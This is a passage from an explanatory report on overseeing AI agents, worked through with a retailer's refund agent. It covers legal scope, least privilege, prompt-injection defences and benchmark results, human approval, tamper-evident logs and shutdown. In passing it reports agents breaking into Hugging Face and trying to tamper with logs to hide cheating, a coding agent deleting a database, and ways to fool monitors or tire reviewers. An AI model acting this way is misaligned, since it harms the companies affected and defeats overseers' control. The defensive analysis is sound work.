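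The first gap Kwon and Casper describe is unclear scope. The AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, yet its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. A model that helps design its successor arguably falls under both the exemption and the definition. The Commission's answers narrow the gap a little by counting internal use of a general-purpose model as placing it on the market, at least when that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. In the United States, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model that stays in the developer's custody. California's and New York's laws cover internal risks and require an assessment before a developer uses a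 model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.

Internal systems are also harder to assess because a developer may change them every day, whereas a released product has versions that an assessor can examine. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that passes an assessment in January, then gains new training, tools and connections throughout February. By March it may be considerably more capable, although the developer could describe each change as too small to report. Regulators have little chance of noticing, because the system has no customers to complain and no outside researchers to test it. They may have the power to demand a model's code without knowing that the model exists. New York requires developers to register themselves, but not the systems they run internally.

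Both of the 2026 break-ins involving OpenAI began in internal tests. A duty that begins on release would not have applied to the unreleased research model used in the Hugging Face attack, even though the damage occurred on another company's servers.

Kwon and Casper compare two ways to decide which systems a law covers. Lawmakers could write a functional trigger, which applies when a system does work that the organisation relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Such access alone would then be enough for a system to be covered, but the regulator would usually have to rely on the company's account of what the system does. Lawmakers could instead set a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a model has used since training. This is easier to verify, but it could cover harmless systems that use a lot of computing power and miss dangerous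 ones that use very little.

The refund agent is easier to oversee than a laboratory's research model. The retailer runs it for its own use, which the AI Act's definition covers, and thousands of customers see the results every day.

### Should the law classify by use or by capability?

People who favour a list of uses argue that harm depends on how a system is used. The same model can suggest a birthday present or reject a job applicant, and only the second can deprive someone of a living. A list can impose compliance duties on the harmful use and leave the harmless one alone. It also relies on information the deploying company has. A retailer, for example, can say what its agent is for but may be unable to measure what the underlying model can do.

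Agents do not reliably keep to their intended purpose. Anthropic's models attacked real companies during exercises, and prompt injection might turn a retailer's refund agent into a tool for collecting addresses. No provider would list either behavior as an intended purpose. Adding more uses to a policy's list of covered uses would not help much, because a refund agent is sensitive due to the permissions the retailer has granted it rather than the task of giving refunds.

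Capability rules are better suited to dangers that do not depend on a system's purpose. If a model can break into computers, it can do so whether its provider sells it for security work or customer service. Only the developer can retrain it, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to know them all. Authorities can also require tests before anyone outside the company has used the model, which would help them oversee internal deployment.

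A capability test reveals little about any particular deployment. Caputo and colleagues note that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, may miss uneven abilities, and do not show how much harm follows when a safeguard fails. They want risk tiers to reflect who will use a system and in what setting. Model developers often lack that information. The developer of the refund agent's model, for example, cannot see that the retailer has given the agent access to 400,000 records for a job that needs one at a time, and could not restrict that access even if it knew.

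The two approaches can be combined, as in the AI Act, which sets duties for providers of the most capable models and separate duties for high-risk uses. Even then, the refund agent could keep access to every customer file while the model's developer met every duty based on capability and the retailer correctly concluded that refunds are not listed as a high-risk use.

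## What limits on access would such a system need?

The retailer can close much of this gap itself, because it controls the systems that the refund agent calls. It can put five controls between a customer's message and a payment: an identity for the agent, proof of whose authority the agent acts under, a short-lived permission for one task, a check by separate software before each action, and caps on amount and rate. Companies have long used versions of all five to manage staff and ordinary software, but these controls are harder to get right for an agent because a stranger's message can change what it requests.

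### An identity for the agent

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against lending an AI agent a person's login in any context, though it describes the practice as common. Lending a clerk's login is the quickest way to connect a refund agent to a retailer's payment system, but if the agent then sends €200 to the wrong person, the log will show the clerk's name. If she denies making the payment, nobody can prove whether she or the agent made it. The system lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that whoever did something cannot credibly deny it later. The agent can also do everything the clerk can, perhaps including changing delivery addresses, and the retailer cannot cut it off without locking the clerk out too.

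NIST wants companies to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie them to the person or system that operates it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, also separates the identity of the running program from that of the task. This matters when a refund agent runs as dozens of copies at once, because an investigator could not tell from one shared name which case a payment belonged to.

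Existing frameworks such as SPIFFE give running programs cryptographic identities, so that they can prove what they are without a stored password. But an identity only helps to establish who acted, and an agent manipulated by a prompt injection still has a valid one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an authorisation gateway on banking tasks. The gateway blocked hostile payments because it had a list of approved payees. Checking identities would not have stopped them, since the planted instructions and the user's real request arrived under the same identity.

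### Acting on somebody's behalf

The usual alternative to lending a password is OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegated authorisation that lets the owner of a resource give a program access to part of it. The program requests particular rights from an authorisation server. If the owner or the company's policy permits them, the server issues a token, a string of characters that represents those rights. The program sends the token with each request, and the system holding the resource rejects any request the token does not cover. A token can be limited to one system and can expire within minutes. The owner can cancel it without changing a password.

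For the refund agent, the retailer's case-handling software could request a token whenever a complaint arrives. The token might last 15 minutes and let the agent read one order and refund up to €200 to the card that paid for it. Traditional OAuth permissions are often much coarser, such as "read customer records". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express finer ones. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying authorisation details from one program to the next, so that an agent delegating part of a job passes on less authority than it has.

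Many companies instead give the agent an API key, a fixed secret that grants access to a whole service until someone changes it. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and NIST notes that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds a simple token can likewise use it until it expires. A protocol called DPoP reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove that it holds a second secret, which is never sent with the token. Keeping credentials out of the agent's context window (the text that the model reads), as OpenAI recommends, prevents the model from revealing them.

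It is less obvious whose authority the refund agent should carry, because the customer starts the case but the money belongs to the retailer. If the agent acts only on the retailer's authority, it becomes the confused deputy described earlier, and any customer can try to use its full powers. A safer permission covers only actions that the agent is allowed to take and the customer is entitled to. The retailer then has to identify the customer, at least by requiring a login. Even a login is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. NIST warns that consumers also share passwords with their own agents, and a company may be unable to tell such an agent from the person.

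### One record instead of 400,000

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its current task needs. For the refund agent, that usually means access to one customer's record per case. The case-handling software should choose the record, using the customer's login, before the model reads the complaint. The agent can then request the record for that case but cannot name another customer. If a message contains a hidden instruction to send somebody else's address, the agent won't have that address.

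Who selects the record matters more than how many records the agent can open per case. Suppose the retailer allowed one record per case but let the agent choose which one. An attacker could then collect a different stranger's details with each complaint. At 5,000 cases a day, collecting every customer's details would take at least 80 days, but the leak would still be serious.

The retailer should also remove bulk export, meaning any function that returns a list of customers or accepts an open-ended search, because a refund never needs one. The permission should end when the case closes, and the software should check permissions before each new action, not only at start-up as the agent did in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave an issued token valid and that cancelling a token may not stop work already under way, so the software has to end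 the task and cancel the token.

Some honest refund requests may need a second record, because the customer has two accounts or is returning a present that somebody else bought. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict. The retailer can start with the usual case and send the rest to a clerk. It would be a mistake to widen the permission for all 5,000 cases because 50 need a second record. A coding or research agent is harder to restrict in this way, because it may have no usual case.

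Permissions also tend to grow without anyone deciding that they should. OpenAI gives the example of a connector, the software that links an agent to another service, that can only read data until an update lets it change data too. It recommends blocking new functions until the responsible person has reviewed them. The systems around an agent also need to be secured, even when its permissions are narrow. NIST cautions that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still exploit a software flaw or find forgotten credentials, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did on a large scale.

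### Meta's Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a design rule published on 31 October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. This limit applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable means of validation must check its work.

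Prompt injection can lead to data theft only if hostile text reaches the agent, the agent has access to data worth stealing, and there is a way to send that data out. In Meta's example, an assistant reads a user's inbox and can send e-mail, so a spam message could tell it to forward private correspondence. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by running it where it has no private data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft.

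The refund agent as first described has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, opens customer records, and both pays money and sends e-mail. It cannot stop reading complaints, and having a clerk approve every payment and reply would defeat its purpose. But the rule applies to each session separately, so the retailer could divide the work. One session reads the complaint, with no access to records or payments, and fills in a short form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. A new session, which never sees the customer's own words, receives the form, opens the record and pays. The form must not have a box for free text, because a hostile instruction could reach the second session through it.

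Limiting access to records also helps. If the agent can open only the complaining customer's record and can reply only to the address on file, a successful attacker mostly obtains their own data, though they might still get an undeserved refund. Meta's rule does not reflect this improvement well, because it treats access to one private record the same as access to 400,000.

The rule is a good test for one kind of attack, but a company that treats it as a general safety standard will miss failures that involve no attacker. Replit's coding agent could have satisfied the rule when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, because it had sensitive access and could make changes but was not acting on hostile input. Meta's own example of an acceptable internal coding agent has the same two properties. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges,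 and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

### A check outside the model

Even a well-restricted agent can request the wrong action, so something other than the model should decide whether each action goes ahead. In *AgentCap* (2026), for instance, separate software intercepts each of the model's tool calls and forwards it only after checking the agent's authorisation. A customer's message can change what the model requests, but that software does not take instructions from the message.

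For refunds, the check can be ordinary code. It confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that nobody has refunded it already, that the amount exceeds neither the price paid nor €200, and that the money goes back to the original card. OpenAI advises placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The €200 limit therefore belongs in the payment system. If it sits in the software around the agent, another agent or someone with a stolen key could bypass it. OpenAI also distinguishes enforced limits from advisory ones. A second model may help spot odd cases, but it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen.

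CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by controlling how information moves through the agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. The interpreter that runs the program labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against a policy and allows or denies the call.

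CaMeL assumes a trusted user, but the refund agent's users are strangers, so the trusted request would have to be the retailer's standing instruction to settle the case under its returns policy. The resulting program might look up the order, use the quarantined model to check whether the complaint describes a broken item, refund the original card if it does, and otherwise pass the case to a clerk. A hidden instruction in the complaint could not add a step, such as e-mailing another customer's address.

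It could still turn the "no" into a "yes". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the program already contained both branches. For a retailer, though, taking the wrong branch means paying a false refund. The customer could also lie about the kettle and get the refund without a prompt injection, because no control on the flow of data can establish whether the kettle is broken.

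### How many attacks get through, and how much work is lost?

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Testers create 949 attack cases by planting hostile instructions in the material the agent reads, then count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. They also count how many ordinary tasks it completes, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all tasks.

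The first two rows below come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which recalculated results for AgentDojo's built-in defences on 76 tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates to others. They measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo adapted for such systems, and lost work on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks. The last row comes from *aiAuthZ*. The models and tasks differ, so the rows should not be ranked against each other.

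| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes tools the task does not need | 6.5% | 69.7%, against 67.1% without it |
| Classifier that looks for hostile text | 7.9% | 42.1%, against 67.1% without it |
| CaMeL around each agent | 0.2%, against 12.9% without it | 21.6 percentage points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, which also covers messages between agents | 0.0%, against 12.9% without it | 24.8 percentage points fewer |
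| Gateway with a list of approved payees | 0%, against 0% without it | 80%, against 100% without it |

The filter's result is the most encouraging for a company with a small budget. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task description and picks the tools the agent will need, and the agent gets no others. This apparently didn't reduce the work completed, although with only 76 tasks the true completion rate could be from about 59 to 80 per cent. The classifier let through a similar share of attacks but reduced completed work by more than a third. But a tool filter would do less for the refund agent, because its attackers want the same tools that honest cases need. The retailer has to restrict which record the agent opens, which card it pays and how much it pays.

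Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original AgentDojo test, CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger drop, averaging 21.6 points across five models, but they used a harder setup with several agents. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. If the refund agent had the same 13.4-point loss, and if it recognised each failure and passed the case on, clerks would get about 670 extra cases a day. At two minutes each, that is work for about three people, compared with 21 to check every case. Refund cases are more alike than the benchmark's tasks, so the real loss may be smaller.

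The attack rate, 12.9 per cent on average, also varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue against taking the zero as a sign that better models are making outside checks unnecessary, because the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and large-scale tests with attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model tried. Even on the fixed set, zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent. For a retailer that strangers can write to as often as they like, an enforced limit still seems worth some lost work.

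All the attacks that got past CaMeL in these tests exploited the hand-over between agents. One agent handled text safely as data, then included it in a message to the next agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The result applies to any company that tests agents one at a time and then combines them, since agents that are secure alone may not be secure together. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on what data may go where, so their figures measure only the effect of separating plans from data, not the added effect of rules about payees or amounts.

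Access rules stop only the actions that people thought to cover when writing them. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. Attacks succeeded in 44 to 71 per cent of banking and messaging cases without the checks, and the benchmark recorded no executed attacks in either group with them. In travel cases with the checks, it recorded at most 1.4 per cent. But the benchmark did not count some hostile payments that passed the check because they went to payees already known to the account. In one travel case, the agent e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, and the policy did not forbid this.

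Strict rules can block legitimate actions. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut completed tasks from 100 to 80 per cent. Both models already resisted the attack without the gateway, so it had no measured benefit in this test, although 20 attacked cases per condition are too few to settle much. Strict rules should cause fewer problems for a refund agent than for a general banking assistant, because the correct payee is almost always the card that paid for the order. They should block few honest customers, mainly those whose cards have expired.

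### Caps, and what they leave open

A request that passes every other check should still count towards a cap. Suppose the payment system stops the refund agent after €50,000 in one day. The exposure is then:

exposure = daily cap × days until someone looks

A cap of €50,000 a day on refunds cuts the maximum loss by 95 per cent, from €1 million to €50,000 if someone checks the totals daily, and from €7 million to €350,000 if they check weekly. All copies of the agent must share one counter, because ten copies with separate €50,000 allowances could refund €500,000 a day.

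The right daily cap depends on how much the retailer normally refunds. If the agent handles 5,000 cases a day and one in five ends in a €40 refund, legitimate refunds total €40,000, so a cap of €50,000 leaves €10,000 to spare. In January, when people return presents, the agent might reach that cap by noon. The retailer could raise it for the season, but the software should not let the agent raise it.

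A thief who knows about the cap can stay below it. In the same example, he could take up to €10,000 a day, or €300,000 in a month, unless somebody compares refunds with returned goods. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble could use up the cap with 250 false claims of €200, so that honest customers get nothing until the next day. Cases above the cap should therefore go to a clerk rather than be refused. An hourly limit would catch a sudden burst, and limits for each order and each customer would catch a large refund that the agent has split into several small ones.

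A payment can also be within the cap and still be wrong. OpenAI imagines an invoice-processing agent that renews a software subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work can continue. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. Similarly, a refund agent might send €150 to every angry customer as goodwill, and each payment would pass a check on amount and card. The retailer has to decide which kinds of action the agent may take, as well as how large they may be, and have a person approve the others.

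Access to money is the easiest kind to cap because losses can be added up. A €50,000 cap doesn't stop the agent from sending out a customer's address, and a leak of one record may matter more to the person concerned than €200 does to the shop. Separate hourly limits on records opened and e-mails sent would slow a leak, and a spending limit on the model itself would stop a runaway bill. But most of the protection for data has to come from not giving the agent the record in the first place.

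### NIST's unfinished standards

The United States has no finished official standard for these controls. NIST has three relevant projects, all voluntary. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched one of them, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research into how agents prove their identity, but it contains no requirements that a company could follow.

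The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, from the same month, is more relevant to the refund agent's problems, but it consists mostly of questions. Besides least privilege, these cover how to link an agent's identity to a human's, how to handle delegated authority, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The first phase it proposes would cover agents inside companies, where the company has more control. The paper leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a shopping agent that a customer sends to claim a refund, and defers public-facing agents to a possible later phase.

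The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk by one of its authors. By mid-November 2026, NIST had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". The practical guide that NIST plans as the final product, with example systems built from commercial technology, has not appeared. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of "AI".)

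The third project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, in which least privilege is control AC-06. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adds guidance for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists two proposed overlays for agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. When NIST updated this page on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text available was an outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. In that January outline, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in the series and planned to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and final versions in 2027 if resources allow.

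The outline's sample text for AC-06 tells an organisation to authorise the minimum access rights that users, services, models and pipelines need for their assigned functions. A retailer can apply that now, and the minimum for the refund agent is fairly easy to find. Companies still lack official guidance on setting a minimum for agents with more varied work, when the model chooses the next step.

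## When must a person approve, what must be recorded, and how is the system stopped?

A refund can pass every automatic check and still be wrong if the customer is lying or the agent has misread the complaint. The retailer may want a clerk to judge such cases. The clerk can approve each action before it happens, approve only those above a threshold, or review the agent's work afterwards.

### Checking everything, checking some, checking later

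The earlier estimate of two minutes per case gives a clerk time to compare the refund with the order. If the clerk also reads the complaint and looks up the customer's past refunds, three minutes is more realistic. Checking all 5,000 cases would then take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 full-time reviewers, which removes most of the reason to have an agent. Checking only the riskiest 2 per cent, or 100 cases, would take five hours a day.

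Reviewing finished cases takes just as long per case, but no customer has to wait and the retailer can choose how many to read. The money may already be gone by then, though the retailer can reduce this problem by holding refunds for a few hours before the payment company sends them, so that a reviewer can still cancel a bad one.

Large vendors mostly use a mix of approaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either approve a proposed action or take control and change its details. The second option would suit refunds, since a clerk could reduce a €180 refund to €40 instead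 of rejecting it.

### Which actions should wait for a person

Prior approval makes most sense for actions that are irreversible, expensive, or expose personal data. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of about a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, having a person approve every irreversible action would add little work overall. The refund agent would still need approval in nearly every case, because it e-mails the customer, and Anthropic gives such an e-mail as its example of an irreversible action.

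The retailer therefore needs a narrower rule. The system can send standard e-mails with fixed wording and refund up to €200 to the original card without approval. A clerk must approve a message that contains personal details or goes to an address not on file, and a refund to a different card.

Actions that weaken the controls also deserve a check, even if they cost no money. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that by default blocks attempts to disable logging, change the agent's own permissions, or search for usable credentials. A refund agent has no legitimate reason to do any of these, so the retailer should withhold the permissions and treat any attempt as a security alert, not a request for a clerk to consider.

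A threshold will still miss some harm. As with the daily cap, attackers can stay just below a limit on amount. A leaked address costs the retailer nothing at first, so a ranking by amount would put it near the bottom. If a model ranks the cases by reading the complaints, hostile text in them can influence the ranking. It is safer to rank by facts the customer cannot write, such as the age of the account, the number of earlier refunds and the destination of the money.

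Checking a random sample of the remaining cases can catch false claims that fall below the threshold. Suppose a thief files 20 such claims a day, and a clerk reads 100 cases picked at random from the 4,900 unchecked ones. The chance that the sample includes at least one false claim is about 1 − (1 − 100/4,900)²⁰, or 34 per cent. Over seven days it rises to 94 per cent. The sample adds five hours of work a day, and catching the fraud still depends on the clerk recognising a false claim on reading it.

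### How often do reviewers catch a bad action?

People asked to approve an agent's actions seem likely to miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with the agent. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

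These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify making the automated check its default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than its owner would. Those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. But even if real owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a tester behind the classifier would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

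Anthropic found that people approve 97 per cent of permission requests in ordinary use of Claude Code. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than safety, yet the gap suggests that people engage more with a whole task than with a single command. A clerk approving an agent's refunds should therefore see the complaint, the order, the proposed payment and the draft reply together, rather than separate requests to open a record or call the payment system.

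Poorly designed approval requests have contributed to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Some reports fell into both groups. People report problems more often than uneventful sessions, so these figures cannot show how common such failures are.

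Approving a step properly is also hard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would while remembering the agent's plan, goals and past actions. Current interfaces help little with this. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described approving actions or asking an agent for repeated fixes while caring only whether the final result worked. They paid more attention when the stakes seemed high, but some gradually became less attentive without noticing at the time.

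A retailer therefore cannot measure oversight by counting approvals. It could copy Anthropic's method and plant a few invented false claims among the clerks' cases each day. After 100 planted claims, it would know the clerks' catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The planted refunds must not reach the payment company, and the clerks should know that such tests happen, though they need not know when.

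### Why more approvals can mean less safety

This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that referring more actions to a person can make a system less safe. The result comes from a model, not a study of people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check.

Suppose 20 of the day's 5,000 refunds are bad. If 31 clerks review everything, each sees about 161 cases. Even if they caught 17 per cent of the bad cases among their first 50 and 5 per cent after that, they would find fewer than two of the 20. Now suppose four clerks review only the riskiest 100 cases, 25 each. If the ranking puts half of the bad refunds in those 100, the clerks would also find fewer than two, but with five hours of work instead of 250. Both results are poor, though refund clerks may well do better than programmers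 in the middle of a task. The comparison still shows that the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of people.

Attackers could deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in the *Singapore Consensus*. An attacker targeting the refund agent might send dozens of dull complaints just above the threshold, followed by the one they want approved. Limiting how many cases each clerk sees in an hour would help, as long as the surplus waits in the queue and does not go through unchecked.

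### The case against approving every step

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to watching and intervening, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

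METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The argument against requiring approval for every action is strong, but it does not justify removing approval from the few actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run for longer. Its evidence also comes mainly from programmers, who can test the result and often watch the agent as it works. No one at the retailer watches individual refund cases, so nobody can interrupt a bad one. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often because their tasks are harder. It still advises people to review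 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automated monitors also miss some unauthorised actions. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague earlier remark as permission. A refund monitor might make the same mistake if a customer wrote that a clerk had already agreed to pay €200. The monitor should check the retailer's own records for that agreement and ignore the customer's account.

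Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A retailer could likewise give its monitor the proposed action and the order, but not the agent's reasons.

### What a usable log holds

Reviewing work afterwards requires a record of it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. The refund agent is not one, but the retailer still needs logs to investigate a complaint. The log entry for each action needs at least the following fields.

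| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, copy 12, with the versions of its model and instructions | Which program acted, and whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Authority | Token for case 48,213, limited to one order and €200 | Whether the agent had permission, and from whom |
| Input | Reference to the customer's message and the record opened | Whether hostile text reached the agent |
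| Tool call | "Refund €40 to the original card" | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Paid, refused or failed, with the old and new values of any changed field | What actually happened, and how to reverse it |
| Approver | Clerk's name, what the screen showed, and the time taken; or "none" | Whether a person had a real chance to object |

Each entry also needs a time and a case number so an investigator can put the steps in order. The log should include refused calls too, because a series of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around a limit.

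The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter told the senators the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by attempting to interfere with logs.

An agent's written reasoning can help an investigator, but it is a poor substitute for a record of its actions. A record of a €200 payment, for example, stays readable whatever the model wrote beforehand, while the reasoning itself may not be readable. At the same hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language people could not fully understand.

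Long, unstructured records are expensive to use. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $400,000 in fees for AI models, which helped METR study about 1,300 transcripts and a huge number of message fragments. That is about $300 per transcript. Refund cases are far shorter, and recording their details in separate fields makes them even cheaper to search. A database query can then list every refund that went to a new card without a person or a model reading the conversations.

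### How chained hashes reveal later changes

An employee who has stolen money through the agent may want to edit the log. A hash function can expose the edit. It turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and changing one character produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

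h₁ = H(entry 1)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

If the employee changes entry 3,000 from €200 to €20, the entry's recalculated hash no longer matches the stored one. If he replaces the stored hash too, entry 3,001 fails the same check, because its hash was calculated from the old hash of entry 3,000. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every later hash in the log.

A computer can do that in seconds, so a chain kept entirely on the retailer's own servers protects only against clumsy editing. The retailer also needs to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside the employee's control, such as an auditor. If it does this every hour, the employee can rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent without being detected, which is about 208 cases if they are spread evenly over the day. The retailer can also use the outside copy to check whether anyone has cut entries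 off the end of the log.

The method cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. For payments, the retailer can compare the log with the payment company's statements. A refund that appears on the statement but not in the log is a serious warning, because it suggests someone used the agent's credentials through another route.

### Full logs and customers' privacy

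A complete log can undo the restrictions on access. If it copies every record the agent opens, and each case concerns a different customer, the log will hold all 400,000 customer files after 80 days. Anyone who can search it will then have the bulk access that the retailer took away from the agent.

One remedy is to log which record and fields the agent opened without copying their contents. But someone investigating a prompt injection needs the exact message the agent read, and a customer may have edited or deleted it since. The retailer can keep messages in a separate, restricted store and put only a reference and a hash in the main log. The hash shows whether the stored message has changed since it was logged.

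This separation also lets the retailer erase a customer's personal details and leave the chain intact. If the details were inside the chain, erasing them would break every later link. Anyone can hash a list of likely e-mail addresses and look for a match, so the software should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, keep that number with the text, and delete both together.

No period for keeping the full contents is obviously right. Deleting them after 30 days would protect customers, but it might have destroyed evidence in the Medicare case and in Anthropic's, where the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months. For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise is to keep full messages for about four months and the log without personal details for several years. The retailer should also record searches of the message store, since a curious employee can misuse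 it as easily as an agent can.

### Stopping takes four separate acts

Suppose a clerk notices at 15:00 that the agent has been granting refunds on false claims all day. It has reached its €50,000 cap with 250 refunds of €200, which the payment company is due to send at 18:00. The clerk halts the model, so the agent makes no more decisions. The payment company still sends the €50,000 at 18:00, because it has already accepted the instructions and can carry them out without the model.

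Revoking credentials is a separate step that blocks other copies of the agent, any sub-agents and anyone who has stolen a token, which halting one copy of the model would not do. But it may not stop the 250 queued refunds either. Somebody has to cancel those with the payment company, and also cancel any e-mails scheduled for later. The last step is to undo whatever has already taken effect.

Stopping an AI system does not always undo what it has already done, as two of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests show. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the public registry. Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted a company's credentials, and only that company could cancel the credentials.

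The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, would make developers of powerful AI systems keep a way to shut them down. TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, objects in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that stopping an agent after a cyber attack does nothing about the foothold it may have left in the victim's network. His company sells products in this field, but the point holds for any agent that can change something outside itself.

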